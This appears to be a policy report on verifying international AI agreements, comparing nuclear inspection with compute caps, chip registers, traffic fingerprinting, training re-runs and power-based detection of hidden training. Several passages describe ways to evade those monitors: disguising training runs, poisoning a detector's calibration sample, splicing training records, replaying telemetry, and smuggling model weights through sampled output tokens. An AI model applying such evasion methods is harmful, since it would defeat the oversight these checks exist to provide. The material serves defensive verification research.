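The IAEA spends only 7% of its verification budget on laboratories. They would take a larger share of a small inspectorate's budget, because much of the cost is the same for ten samples as for a thousand. The IAEA shares the work with a network of national laboratories, as the OPCW does. Demand for analysis can grow without any new sites. The number of samples the IAEA submitted for analysis rose by about 11% between 2020–2021 and 2022–2023.

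### Losing access in Iran

Iran had more monitoring per site than almost any other country, and since June 2025 the IAEA has been unable to check most of those sites. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined in on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for their safety.

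In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. It agreed on new inspection procedures in September, then cancelled them in November after the board passed another resolution. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's board, states that Iran had declared 22 facilities and one other location, but that in the preceding months the agency had inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power station. Damage can't fully explain this, because 13 of the facilities were unharmed in the attacks of June 2025. Three of these were reactor units at Bushehr, including two still under construction, and inspectors could not get into the other ten.

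The most worrying gap concerns 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA (2026) recounted that in July 2025 it had reminded Iran of its one-month goal for checking such material and said that a check was already overdue. Well over a year later, inspectors still had not seen the uranium. In June 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, noted "with grave concern" that the agency had been unable to draw any conclusion for 2025 about material at key Iranian sites.

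The agency had money and staff for this work. Its 2026 budget included €10.5 million for ordinary safeguards in Iran and €2.3 million for monitoring the 2015 deal, plus another €4.6 million that it hoped to raise from donors. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that inspectors had long been ready to return and faced no technical obstacle (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Bushehr was again the only place inspectors had visited that quarter.

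Iran says inspections would conflict with its security while the threat of attack continues. The argument is self-serving, since secrecy would also help a government that wanted to build a bomb, but it isn't absurd. An inspection report with the uranium's exact location would help anyone planning to bomb it. A government might have the same worry about giving inspectors a list of its largest data centres.

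Satellite images are the main substitute for on-site inspection that the IAEA can buy. Early in 2026 they showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. The agency does not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

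Some of the loss may be permanent. The agency has not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and can't say how many machines the country now has. If inspectors return, they will have to reconstruct more than five years of production from Iranian records and whatever parts they can find.

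## What inspectors would have to check in AI development

Nuclear inspectors know what to look for because physicists can estimate how much plutonium makes a bomb. AI inspectors would need an equally concrete rule. A common suggestion is a cap on compute, which would ban training runs above a set number of operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements, four of which set such a cap, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

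The level of the cap determines how small a site inspectors have to worry about. If an H100 chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, developers would reach the various caps after these times:

| Cap (operations) | With 100,000 chips | With 10,000 chips | With 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
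| 10^27 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

If governments capped AI training runs at 10^26 operations, breaking the cap would take about 2.9 million chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). A university with 1,000 chips would need about eight years, so inspectors could largely ignore it. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, the same university could break the rule in a month. Newer chips are faster, which shortens these times.

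Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification into four jobs. Developers and data-centre operators first declare what computing they own and what they have used it for. Inspectors then have to establish that:

- the declared training runs happened as described;
- those runs comply with the rule;
- the declared data centres did no other large jobs;
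- nobody has a large data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that is missing from the declarations.

Once inspectors trust the description of a training run, they can check compliance with a compute cap by calculating the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of data, which is simple arithmetic. A rule about what models can do would also require testing the models.

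### Registering and counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech way to start verifying compliance. Governments would report every data centre that houses AI chips. Operators would enter each chip's identity, owner and location in a central register, and update the entry when they sell or move the chip. Inspectors would visit, pick chips from the register at random and ask to see them. Between visits, cameras and checks at the doors would make it hard to carry chips out.

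Inspectors can detect a large diversion by checking a small sample of chips. If an operator has registered 20,000 chips at a site but secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At ten minutes a chip, that takes about ten hours. Detecting a diversion of only 20 chips with the same confidence would require checking about 2,800, but 20 chips are too few to breach a cap of 10^26.

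The inspectors for this job would need to recognise the hardware but would not need to be machine-learning researchers. They would have to open some servers, because the operator controls the software that reports serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart thought the register and the counts could be ready in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though inspections take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits.

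The first inventory would be the hardest, since millions of chips are already in use and no central register covers them. New chips are easier to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the authorities could also ask an owner at short notice to send back particular chips. It rates this check as being as strong as an on-site inspection and less intrusive. Chips that report their own location might eventually replace some visits.

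### Accounting for chip time

Inspectors can count chips to establish how much work a site could do. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting" to find out what work it did. The operator logs every job, proves that as many entries as possible are accurate, and shows that the remaining unexplained computation is too small for a violation.

A site with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days available in 90 days. Breaking the cap takes 2.9 million, so the operator has to account for at least 6.1 million. But five sites that each leave 600,000 chip-days unexplained together have enough for a forbidden run, and developers are getting better at splitting a run across several sites. The body would therefore have to allow each site far fewer unexplained chip-days and track the total across a whole country.

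An operator could also hide work by understating how efficiently its chips run. Baker and colleagues note that chips may deliver anything from less than 1% to around 90% of their top speed, depending on the job and the software. If an operator claims to get 30% but gets 45%, the declared jobs take only two thirds of the logged time, which leaves a third for undeclared work. To catch this, the body would need engineers who know how fast a well-run job should be. It would also want measurements that do not come from the operator, such as the power readings that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses to look for hidden training.

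Another option is to make large training runs impractical. During training, chips have to keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to a model's parameters, whereas a model answering users only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. At two bytes per gradient, a full set for a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes. Sending it once over a link of 50 megabytes a second would take 11 hours, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

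Network engineers could limit data transfer using existing equipment, and inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart considered this feasible within a year and one of the best choices if governments needed verification soon. However, the limits could block permitted services that send a lot of data, such as video, and developers could get around them with new training methods that exchange less data.

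### Recording data traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that records everything entering and leaving a data centre without showing it to inspectors. The device sits on every data cable between the AI chips and the outside world. For each batch of data, it computes a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Any change in the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data.

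The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator has to keep the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data into a secure computing facility. The facility repeats the work and reports whether the declared model really produced those outputs. If the operator has falsified a fraction p of the records, k random checks will catch at least one false record with probability

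1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false, inspectors need to check 3,200 randomly chosen records to have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If one in ten is false, 29 checks are enough for a 95% chance. These numbers stay the same however much data the site handles.

Much of the device's design is meant to let both sides trust it. A passive splitter gives the operator a copy of the light signal that carries the hashes, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is going to the inspectors. The device overwrites some of the technical labels on each data packet with random numbers to stop the operator from hiding messages in them. Each side contributes to those numbers and commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the result.

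The largest remaining leak is through the AI's answers. Models choose words partly at random, and an operator could hide a message in those choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with checks, the operator of a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days in the worst case. Making the computations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The device also can't stop a secret run inside the building. It only makes the results harder to send out by cable, so guards would still have to stop people from carrying them out on a drive.

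The team expects the main cost of a demonstration device to be a few months' work by a small group of engineers, with the parts costing less. That is very little compared with the cost of inspections, but as of June 2026 the design still had to be demonstrated in hardware and tested by security experts trying to break it.

Baker and colleagues also consider tapping the connections between chips inside a data centre. These taps would reveal more about what the chips are computing. But at 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample of the data. Nobody yet has a complete method for proving from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program.

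### Re-running part of a training run

A developer may declare a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the cap. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so researchers propose repeating small parts. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early version of this approach for international agreements. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model to the chips' memory. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the training record that explains each one, including the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

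*SciCheck* (2026), a design for checking scientists' training runs, gives a clear procedure for testing such a record:

1. The scientist divides the run into short segments, hashes the checkpoints and publishes a hash that covers them all. Changing a checkpoint afterwards would no longer match it.
2. A random draw picks the segments to check. The random numbers come from an event after publication, so nobody can prepare only the right segments.
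3. The checker loads the checkpoint at the start of a chosen segment, confirms that it matches the published hash and repeats the training steps on the recorded data.
4. The checker compares the result with the recorded end of the segment. An honest record should match apart from small numerical differences.

Such records would also let inspectors check a run that started and finished between two visits, as long as the developer published the hashes at the time.

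The body would need a modest amount of computing. Repeating 0.1% of a training run at the cap would take about 2,900 chip-days, or 11 days on 256 chips. It could not use many fewer chips, however, because of the memory required. Training commonly needs around 16 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 200 80-gigabyte H100s.

Getting the same answer twice is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that different chips, or the same chip with a different schedule, can produce such discrepancies, which build up over a long run. Inspectors therefore have to accept near matches, which leaves some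 room for cheating.

A developer could also cheat by joining two records. Suppose it uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model but declares only the last 9 × 10^25, attached to a short, genuine record of a fresh start. Every segment except the join would pass because the developer did compute it. If the run has 10,000 segments and inspectors repeat 100, they have a 1% chance of picking the join. Baker and colleagues suggest instead testing every checkpoint in ways that need little computation, for example by looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters. They would also require developers to use verifiably random starting values and, where possible, a random order of data. These defences have had only limited experimental testing, and someone may find an attack that gets past them.

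Scher and Thiergart rated partial re-running as moderately feasible and one to five years away. More recent work does not suggest that the problem is solved. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), a 2021 method that helped inspire these proposals is impractical at scale because it relies on frequently sending chunks of model updates. Mathematical proofs of the whole computation would give stronger guarantees, but they require a lot of computation, and several existing methods work only for tiny models.

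### Computers that both sides can trust

Re-running a segment requires the developer's model, code and data. No leading company would send these to foreign inspectors, and the inspectors should not trust a result from the company's own computer. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips in a place that both sides help to secure.

The inspectors supply the chips, install them and make sure nobody tampers with them. The developer controls the space around the chips, where its guards supervise the operators and check that nobody leaves with a storage device. Metal shielding can block radio signals. The developer also limits what the cluster sends out, perhaps to a single yes or no for each test. The inspectors can trust the answer because they control the chips, and the developer knows that such a short answer can't contain a model of several terabytes.

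This would take computer-security specialists, guards from both sides and engineers who can get the developer's software to run on the inspectors' machines. The same American chip would best match an American developer's results, but Chinese inspectors might suspect that it contains a hidden function that falsifies the test. Baker and colleagues would check some results on other hardware, although the matches would be less exact. In 2025, they listed building such clusters among the main open tasks.

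### Asking the people who work there

Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology. Training a leading model takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Data-centre builders, maintenance staff and chip suppliers may also notice signs of a violation.

Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control, because an anonymous phone line would be too weak if a government were watching its engineers. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something. Employees could read the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work and report anything false. The employer and the inspectors would agree on the questions beforehand to protect trade secrets.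 The oversight body could also reward employees who make reports, and governments could offer them asylum.

If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. Assuming independence overstates these chances, because a government can choose loyal people and threaten all of them at once. As AI does more of the engineering, a violation may also require fewer people.

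Ordinary interviews can help even when nobody intends to reveal anything, because large groups struggle to keep a false story consistent. Interviews helped UNSCOM establish that Iraq's biological declarations were wrong. An AI body would need interviewers with enough technical knowledge to notice when an engineer's account of a training run makes no sense. It would also need interpreters and people who can protect sources.

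### The chance of visiting the right site

Most of these checks depend on inspectors going to the right place. If they choose n of N declared sites at random, and d of the sites are in violation, the chance of visiting at least one violator is

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible visiting lists that contain no violator.

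Suppose there are 200 declared sites, five are in violation and inspectors visit 40 chosen at random. The probability that the first site visited is compliant is 195/200. If it is, the probability for the second is 194/199, and so on down to 156/161 for the fortieth. Multiplying the 40 fractions gives 0.32, so the chance of visiting at least one violator is about 68%. If only one site is in violation, the chance is 40/200, or 20%. Inspectors would have to visit 74 sites to have a 90% chance of visiting at least one of five violators.

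Under a compute cap, a single violator is more realistic than several, since one site with 100,000 chips could exceed the cap in a month. Inspectors can improve their chances of finding it by going more often to the largest sites, or to those with the most unexplained chip time.

The probability of detection is 68% only if every visit to a violator exposes the violation. Inspectors might count the right number of chips and leave without learning that the chips had trained a forbidden model. If they recognise the violation on half of such visits, the probability falls to 41%. The tools for checking training records and data traffic could raise this recognition rate.

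The formula also leaves out undeclared sites, which are not on the list inspectors draw from. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 10% of hidden sites, the whole system's detection probability is about 10%.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the job most likely to fail first as a cap is lowered. Satellites work well for detecting sites down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power around 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that identifies data centres found all those above 10 megawatts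 and missed all four smaller ones.

Inspectors would have more data centres to check if they included smaller ones. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to examine individually, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The 10-megawatt limit on what analysts can examine comes from a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to go lower. These figures also assume that nobody is hiding data centres. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

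Sales records are a useful second source. The research group Epoch AI has located large facilities that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, which might leave about a million unaccounted for. If a tenth of those were in one place and performed like H100s, they could exceed a cap of 10^26 operations in a month.

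Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips and much less into searching for buildings. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, they would need to search for existing chips only once, when the agreement began. Tracking chips seems the better plan, and it resembles the way UNSCOM used foreign sales records to find Iraq's missing growth media. It depends on cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, and it does little about chips that are already missing.

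A hidden site too small to break a compute cap could still be used to break a ban on certain research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the possibility that a developer could do banned research on secret chips, then use what it learned in a large run at a monitored site. Inspectors would therefore have to review the methods used in large declared runs as well as the size of the runs.

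### Using access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the mechanisms they studied needed years of development, but that more access could often make up for this. An inspector who can read the code running on a cluster does not need a tamper-proof monitoring chip. Their estimates of when each method could be ready date from November 2024:

| Job | With more physical access | With less access but newer technology |
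|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Register and physical counts (under a year) | Chips that report their location (2–4 years) |
| Rule out a large training run | Slow links between groups of chips, with cameras and inspections (under a year) | Secure processors that monitor the chips (2–5 years) |
| Check a declared run | Inspectors read the code (little development needed) | Partial re-running on a trusted cluster (1–5 years) |

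A body could start work before engineers finish the better tools, but the methods available soonest require the most from governments. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The American government's position in September 2026 was far from that. The better tools would reveal less, which could make an agreement easier to accept, so they would be most useful to the governments least willing to admit inspectors now.

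Baker and colleagues would combine both approaches in six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four jobs:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do;
- taps on the data that chips exchange;
- sensors that measure things such as power use, together with partial re-running;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- spying by national intelligence agencies.

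The scheme is based on published research and 18 interviews with specialists in fields such as hardware, computer security and international relations, who were asked to point out mistakes or answer technical questions. The interviews are useful evidence about what might go wrong, but they did not test the system. According to the report, the three layers that rely on people are the most available, though their effectiveness is uncertain, and cheaters will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

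The chip layer may take the longest to build. Skilled attackers have often defeated existing security features, and engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding taps and sensors to existing data centres would avoid some of this expense, but precise measurements might require one device for every chip.

If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, together they would have a 98% chance of catching it. Real layers would share some weaknesses. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both. A small, loyal team at an undeclared site could avoid both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The intelligence layer is more independent of the others, but an international body would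 not control it. The body would have to rely on tips from governments, as the IAEA often has, and check them itself.

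## What trials of the tools have shown

Most of the tools for checking AI development are still designs, but in 2026 researchers tested several on working chips. Researchers have studied electricity use the most. The current a chip draws depends on what it is computing, and an inspector can measure it from outside without seeing any code or trusting the owner's software.

### Measuring the current into one chip

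In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100. They took about ten million measurements a second while the chip trained or ran 17 openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. They also recorded 25 kinds of non-AI work, such as sorting numbers and copying data. The 930 recordings lasted five seconds each, less than 80 minutes in total.

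Training repeats three steps. The model makes predictions, the chip calculates how to correct them, and the chip then updates the model's parameters. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, needs only the first step. During the update, the chip probably has to wait for its memory, so its current dips briefly. A program trained on labelled recordings could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models not included in those recordings. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

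The two researchers then tried to fool their own program with four disguises, each of which slowed training, by 28% to 69% in the examples they measured. They tested the program on each disguise after training it on the others, and for three of them it caught at least 99% of the recordings. The fourth disguise changes only a small set of added parameters and hides each update in a long stretch of inference, and the program caught it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote that rule after finding out which disguise worked, and a government's engineers would not show inspectors their best disguise in advance.

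This set-up had one chip doing one job at a time, whereas a large training run in a data centre spreads a model over thousands of chips. An inspector would also need physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site. The volume of data is a smaller problem. At two bytes a measurement, 100,000 chips would produce about two terabytes a second. Keeping only one measurement in 256 would cut that to under eight gigabytes a second, and Gargiulo and Kulp still got about 95% accuracy when they did this.

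False alarms may be harder to manage. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of supply current on one H200 and trained a program to recognize only permitted work and flag anything else. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The program caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could respond only when thousands of chips raise the alarm together, as they should in a large training run, but this approach would need testing on a real cluster.

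Kimpson also found a way to stop the monitor from detecting hidden training. The monitor needs a sample of permitted work to set its alarm threshold, and the operator controls the chip while inspectors record that sample. Adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute sample made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without any warning. Inspectors who tested it with ordinary, undisguised training would have seen it respond normally. They would therefore have to supervise the first recording closely, which again requires people on site.

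### Built-in sensors and building meters

Chips already report their own power use, temperature and memory use, so inspectors would not need to fit probes. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings once a second from nine types of Nvidia chip, in 1,404 runs. Their program recognised training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training.

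They also tested the program over five rounds, inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the program after each round. In the last round, the evader could study the program and pause the evader's training whenever the program rated it suspicious. These disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After more retraining, the program caught 43% to 87% of disguises of this kind that it had not been trained on. When the evader's training ran on several chips at once, the program caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs, because the chips have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. This is encouraging for large runs, although the biggest machine in the trial had eight chips.

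The readings pass through software that the owner controls, so the owner could replay earlier readings from permitted work while training a model. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware prevents this, so the approach depends on security features that engineers have yet to build into chips.

A meter on the building's power supply would avoid that dependence. In a large training run, all the chips compute together and then pause together to exchange data, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues built a program that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs while falsely flagging 1% of inference, using a meter that takes just two readings a second. One of eight disguises worked well, hiding up to 73% of five-minute stretches. But over a full day the program caught at least 87%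 of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, the disguise also made the developer use roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

If 200 sites each had such a meter, a 0.1% daily rate would mean about 73 false alarms a year, few enough for inspectors to follow up. But the team tested the program on simulated electricity data, and other work with a regular rhythm can also trigger it. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) provides some physical evidence that the signal exists at this scale. In its measurements of cloud data centres, synchronised peaks during training left about 3% of power capacity to spare, against 21% during inference. The obvious next experiment is to meter a real data centre whose owner agrees to run both training and inference.

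Even a tool that detected training perfectly could become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that developers increasingly improve a model's performance by using more compute for inference, and that training and inference may come to look more alike.

### Checking a chip's location from afar

A chip's response time limits how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a question and gets the answer four milliseconds later, the signal has travelled both ways in that time, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The chip signs its answer with a secret key so that another machine can't reply in its place.

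*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that a rudimentary version of location checking, which estimates a chip's distance from how quickly it replies to a server, has worked on H100s. A slow reply proves little because the owner can easily delay it. A fast reply is better evidence that the chip is nearby, but ordinary networks are much slower than light. If inspectors base their cut-off on ordinary network speeds, a smuggler with a fast private line could make a distant chip seem closer. Someone could also take over the server that does the timing.

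The timing servers must also be at their recorded locations. In a test in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), one of the 169 servers that replied gave a time that was physically impossible for its registered location. The method discards such outliers, so one wrong location has little effect on the result. As a further safeguard, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences as well as timing its replies.

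Nvidia has developed location software that works on the same principle, using Nvidia's own servers for the timing. It was due to appear first on Blackwell, the generation after the H200. According to *5G CATS* (2026), the software shows only whether a chip is inside or outside its authorised region. Its use is optional, so a smuggler would presumably leave it off. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a US House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would make location checks compulsory for exported advanced chips.

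These checks cannot track a chip in a shipping crate, because they work only when the chip is switched on and connected. Under a compulsory scheme, inspectors would at least know which chips were not responding, but they would then have to find out whether each one was stolen, broken or still in its box.

### Proving that a declared run took place

Inspectors can't check a training run just by repeating all of it and comparing the two models. *SciCheck* explains that runs with different random starting values end in different but equally valid models. This is another reason, besides the cost, to re-run only short stretches.

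*Training Witnesses* presents the most practical trial so far. Its software takes a compact fingerprint of the model at every update and repeats a random 1% of the updates. On models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the software almost always detected when someone had added, removed or swapped enough data to corrupt the model. In the main tests, on two chips, it made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. If the 87-day run in the earlier example also took 19% longer, it would last about 104 days.

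That example had a trillion parameters, 500 times as many as the largest model in the trial. A more serious problem for a treaty is that part of the checking software runs on the trainer's own computer, protected only by disguised code. The method assumes that the trainer can't forge what this software does. It may be good enough for its intended purpose of keeping scientists honest, but a state would have far more skilled people to attack it.

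Mathematical proofs would require less trust, but one existing method takes up to a second per training update for a model of only 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would take up to 28 hours per update, and training needs many thousands of updates. None of these methods would show that the declared training run was the only one.

### Smuggled chips as a field test

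The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Enforcing those rules is the nearest thing to a field test of chip tracking, and smugglers have repeatedly got large shipments through. Prosecutors have described these cases:

| Case | Equipment | Method, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa | 400 A100 chips exported; agents stopped another 50 H200s | The buyer posed as a property company |
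| Houston | $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | New labels with an invented brand name |
| New York | $510 million of servers diverted in a few weeks of 2025 | A Southeast Asian company posed as the final user |
| Los Angeles | Over $300 million of servers | Papers gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination |
| Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers reached China | Staff at Nvidia and a server maker took part |

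The numbers for Tampa and Houston come from *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), and the Los Angeles number comes from the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). Prosecutors in the Taiwanese case described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

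The New York case suggests that replicas could deceive inspectors who count chips. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. When the manufacturer, Super Micro, sent its compliance staff to check on them in August 2025, the smugglers had filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas, and the staff recorded 2,107 servers. In December, before a visit by US government inspectors, surveillance cameras filmed men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

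At an assumed $50,000 a chip, including its share of the server, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips. Even if they were no faster than H100s, they could exceed a cap of 10^26 operations in under ten months. A random check of serial numbers would have found every server present, however large the sample. Inspectors would need to switch the machines on and verify the chips' identities cryptographically.

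EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions. These have produced some guilty pleas and judgments, but much of the smuggling is still only alleged. Willy Sun, a broker in the New York case, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. The cases establish that large-scale smuggling is possible, but they include only schemes that investigators found, so they can't show how many chips reached China overall.

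The evidence in these cases includes camera footage, messages, bank transfers and false paperwork. Criminal investigators can compel banks and companies to hand over records, which an international inspectorate could probably get only through a national government. Journalists have also found leads. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Ten days before that report, the US Commerce Department had announced that chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States, but a buyer's address may not reliably show who will use the chips.

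Supporters of chip registers could fairly argue that American export controls have never tested their plan. The system that failed relied on paperwork and occasional visits. The United States has no central register of chip owners and does not require exported chips to report their location.

### The American enforcement office

That system also has few people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that its enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million for the 2026 financial year, and called these resources "spread too thin" (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The unit has 25 officials overseas, up from the 12 that Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported a year earlier. They have to cover every product under the bureau's export controls, from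 software to chipmaking machines.

The US administration wants 669 positions, 65 of them overseas, and $301 million for 2027. Congress may not provide all of it. For 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as a whole requested $303 million, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), but Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* puts its actual funding at $235 million. The bureau also lacks a long-term workforce plan, according to GAO, the US government's audit office.

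The present enforcement budget is about $408,000 (€350,000) per position, more than twice the figure for the OPCW's Inspections programme. Each of the 370 extra positions would cost about $484,000. An AI inspectorate that had to investigate smuggling as well as visit declared sites could therefore cost more per position than the OPCW's figures suggest.

### Ready now or years away

An inspectorate could start with methods that need trained people more than new technology. Its staff could visit sites, authenticate chips and trace a sample of sales from factory to data centre. Between visits, they could direct a site's employees through the building by live video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that AI could fake the video, and suggests giving unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

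| Tool | When inspectors could use it | Main work left | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, sales records and guided video | First day | Legal access and training | Mostly staff time |
| Remote location checks | About a year | Chip software and timing servers | Under $1 million, then $2.5–12.5 million a year |
| Building power meters | After trials at real sites | Tests on measured data | – |
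| Power probes on chips | Probably years | Tests on large clusters; protection from tampering | – |
| Proof of a large training run | Probably years | Larger models and hostile testing | – |

A dash means there is no known estimate. At the top of the range, running the timing servers would cost about a third of what the OPCW spends on verification. That estimate leaves out the staff who would investigate suspicious results. For technology further from use, the estimates given earlier range from a few months' engineering for a demonstration traffic recorder to $120 billion for replacing 4 million chips.

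## What bodies that already test AI models have and lack

Governments have made much more progress in testing AI models than in inspecting the chips that train them. Britain, the United States, the European Union and Australia each have an office that does some of this testing. Companies also give unreleased models to METR, a non-profit evaluator in California. None of these bodies searches data centres for models that a developer has kept to itself.

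### Staff, money and legal powers

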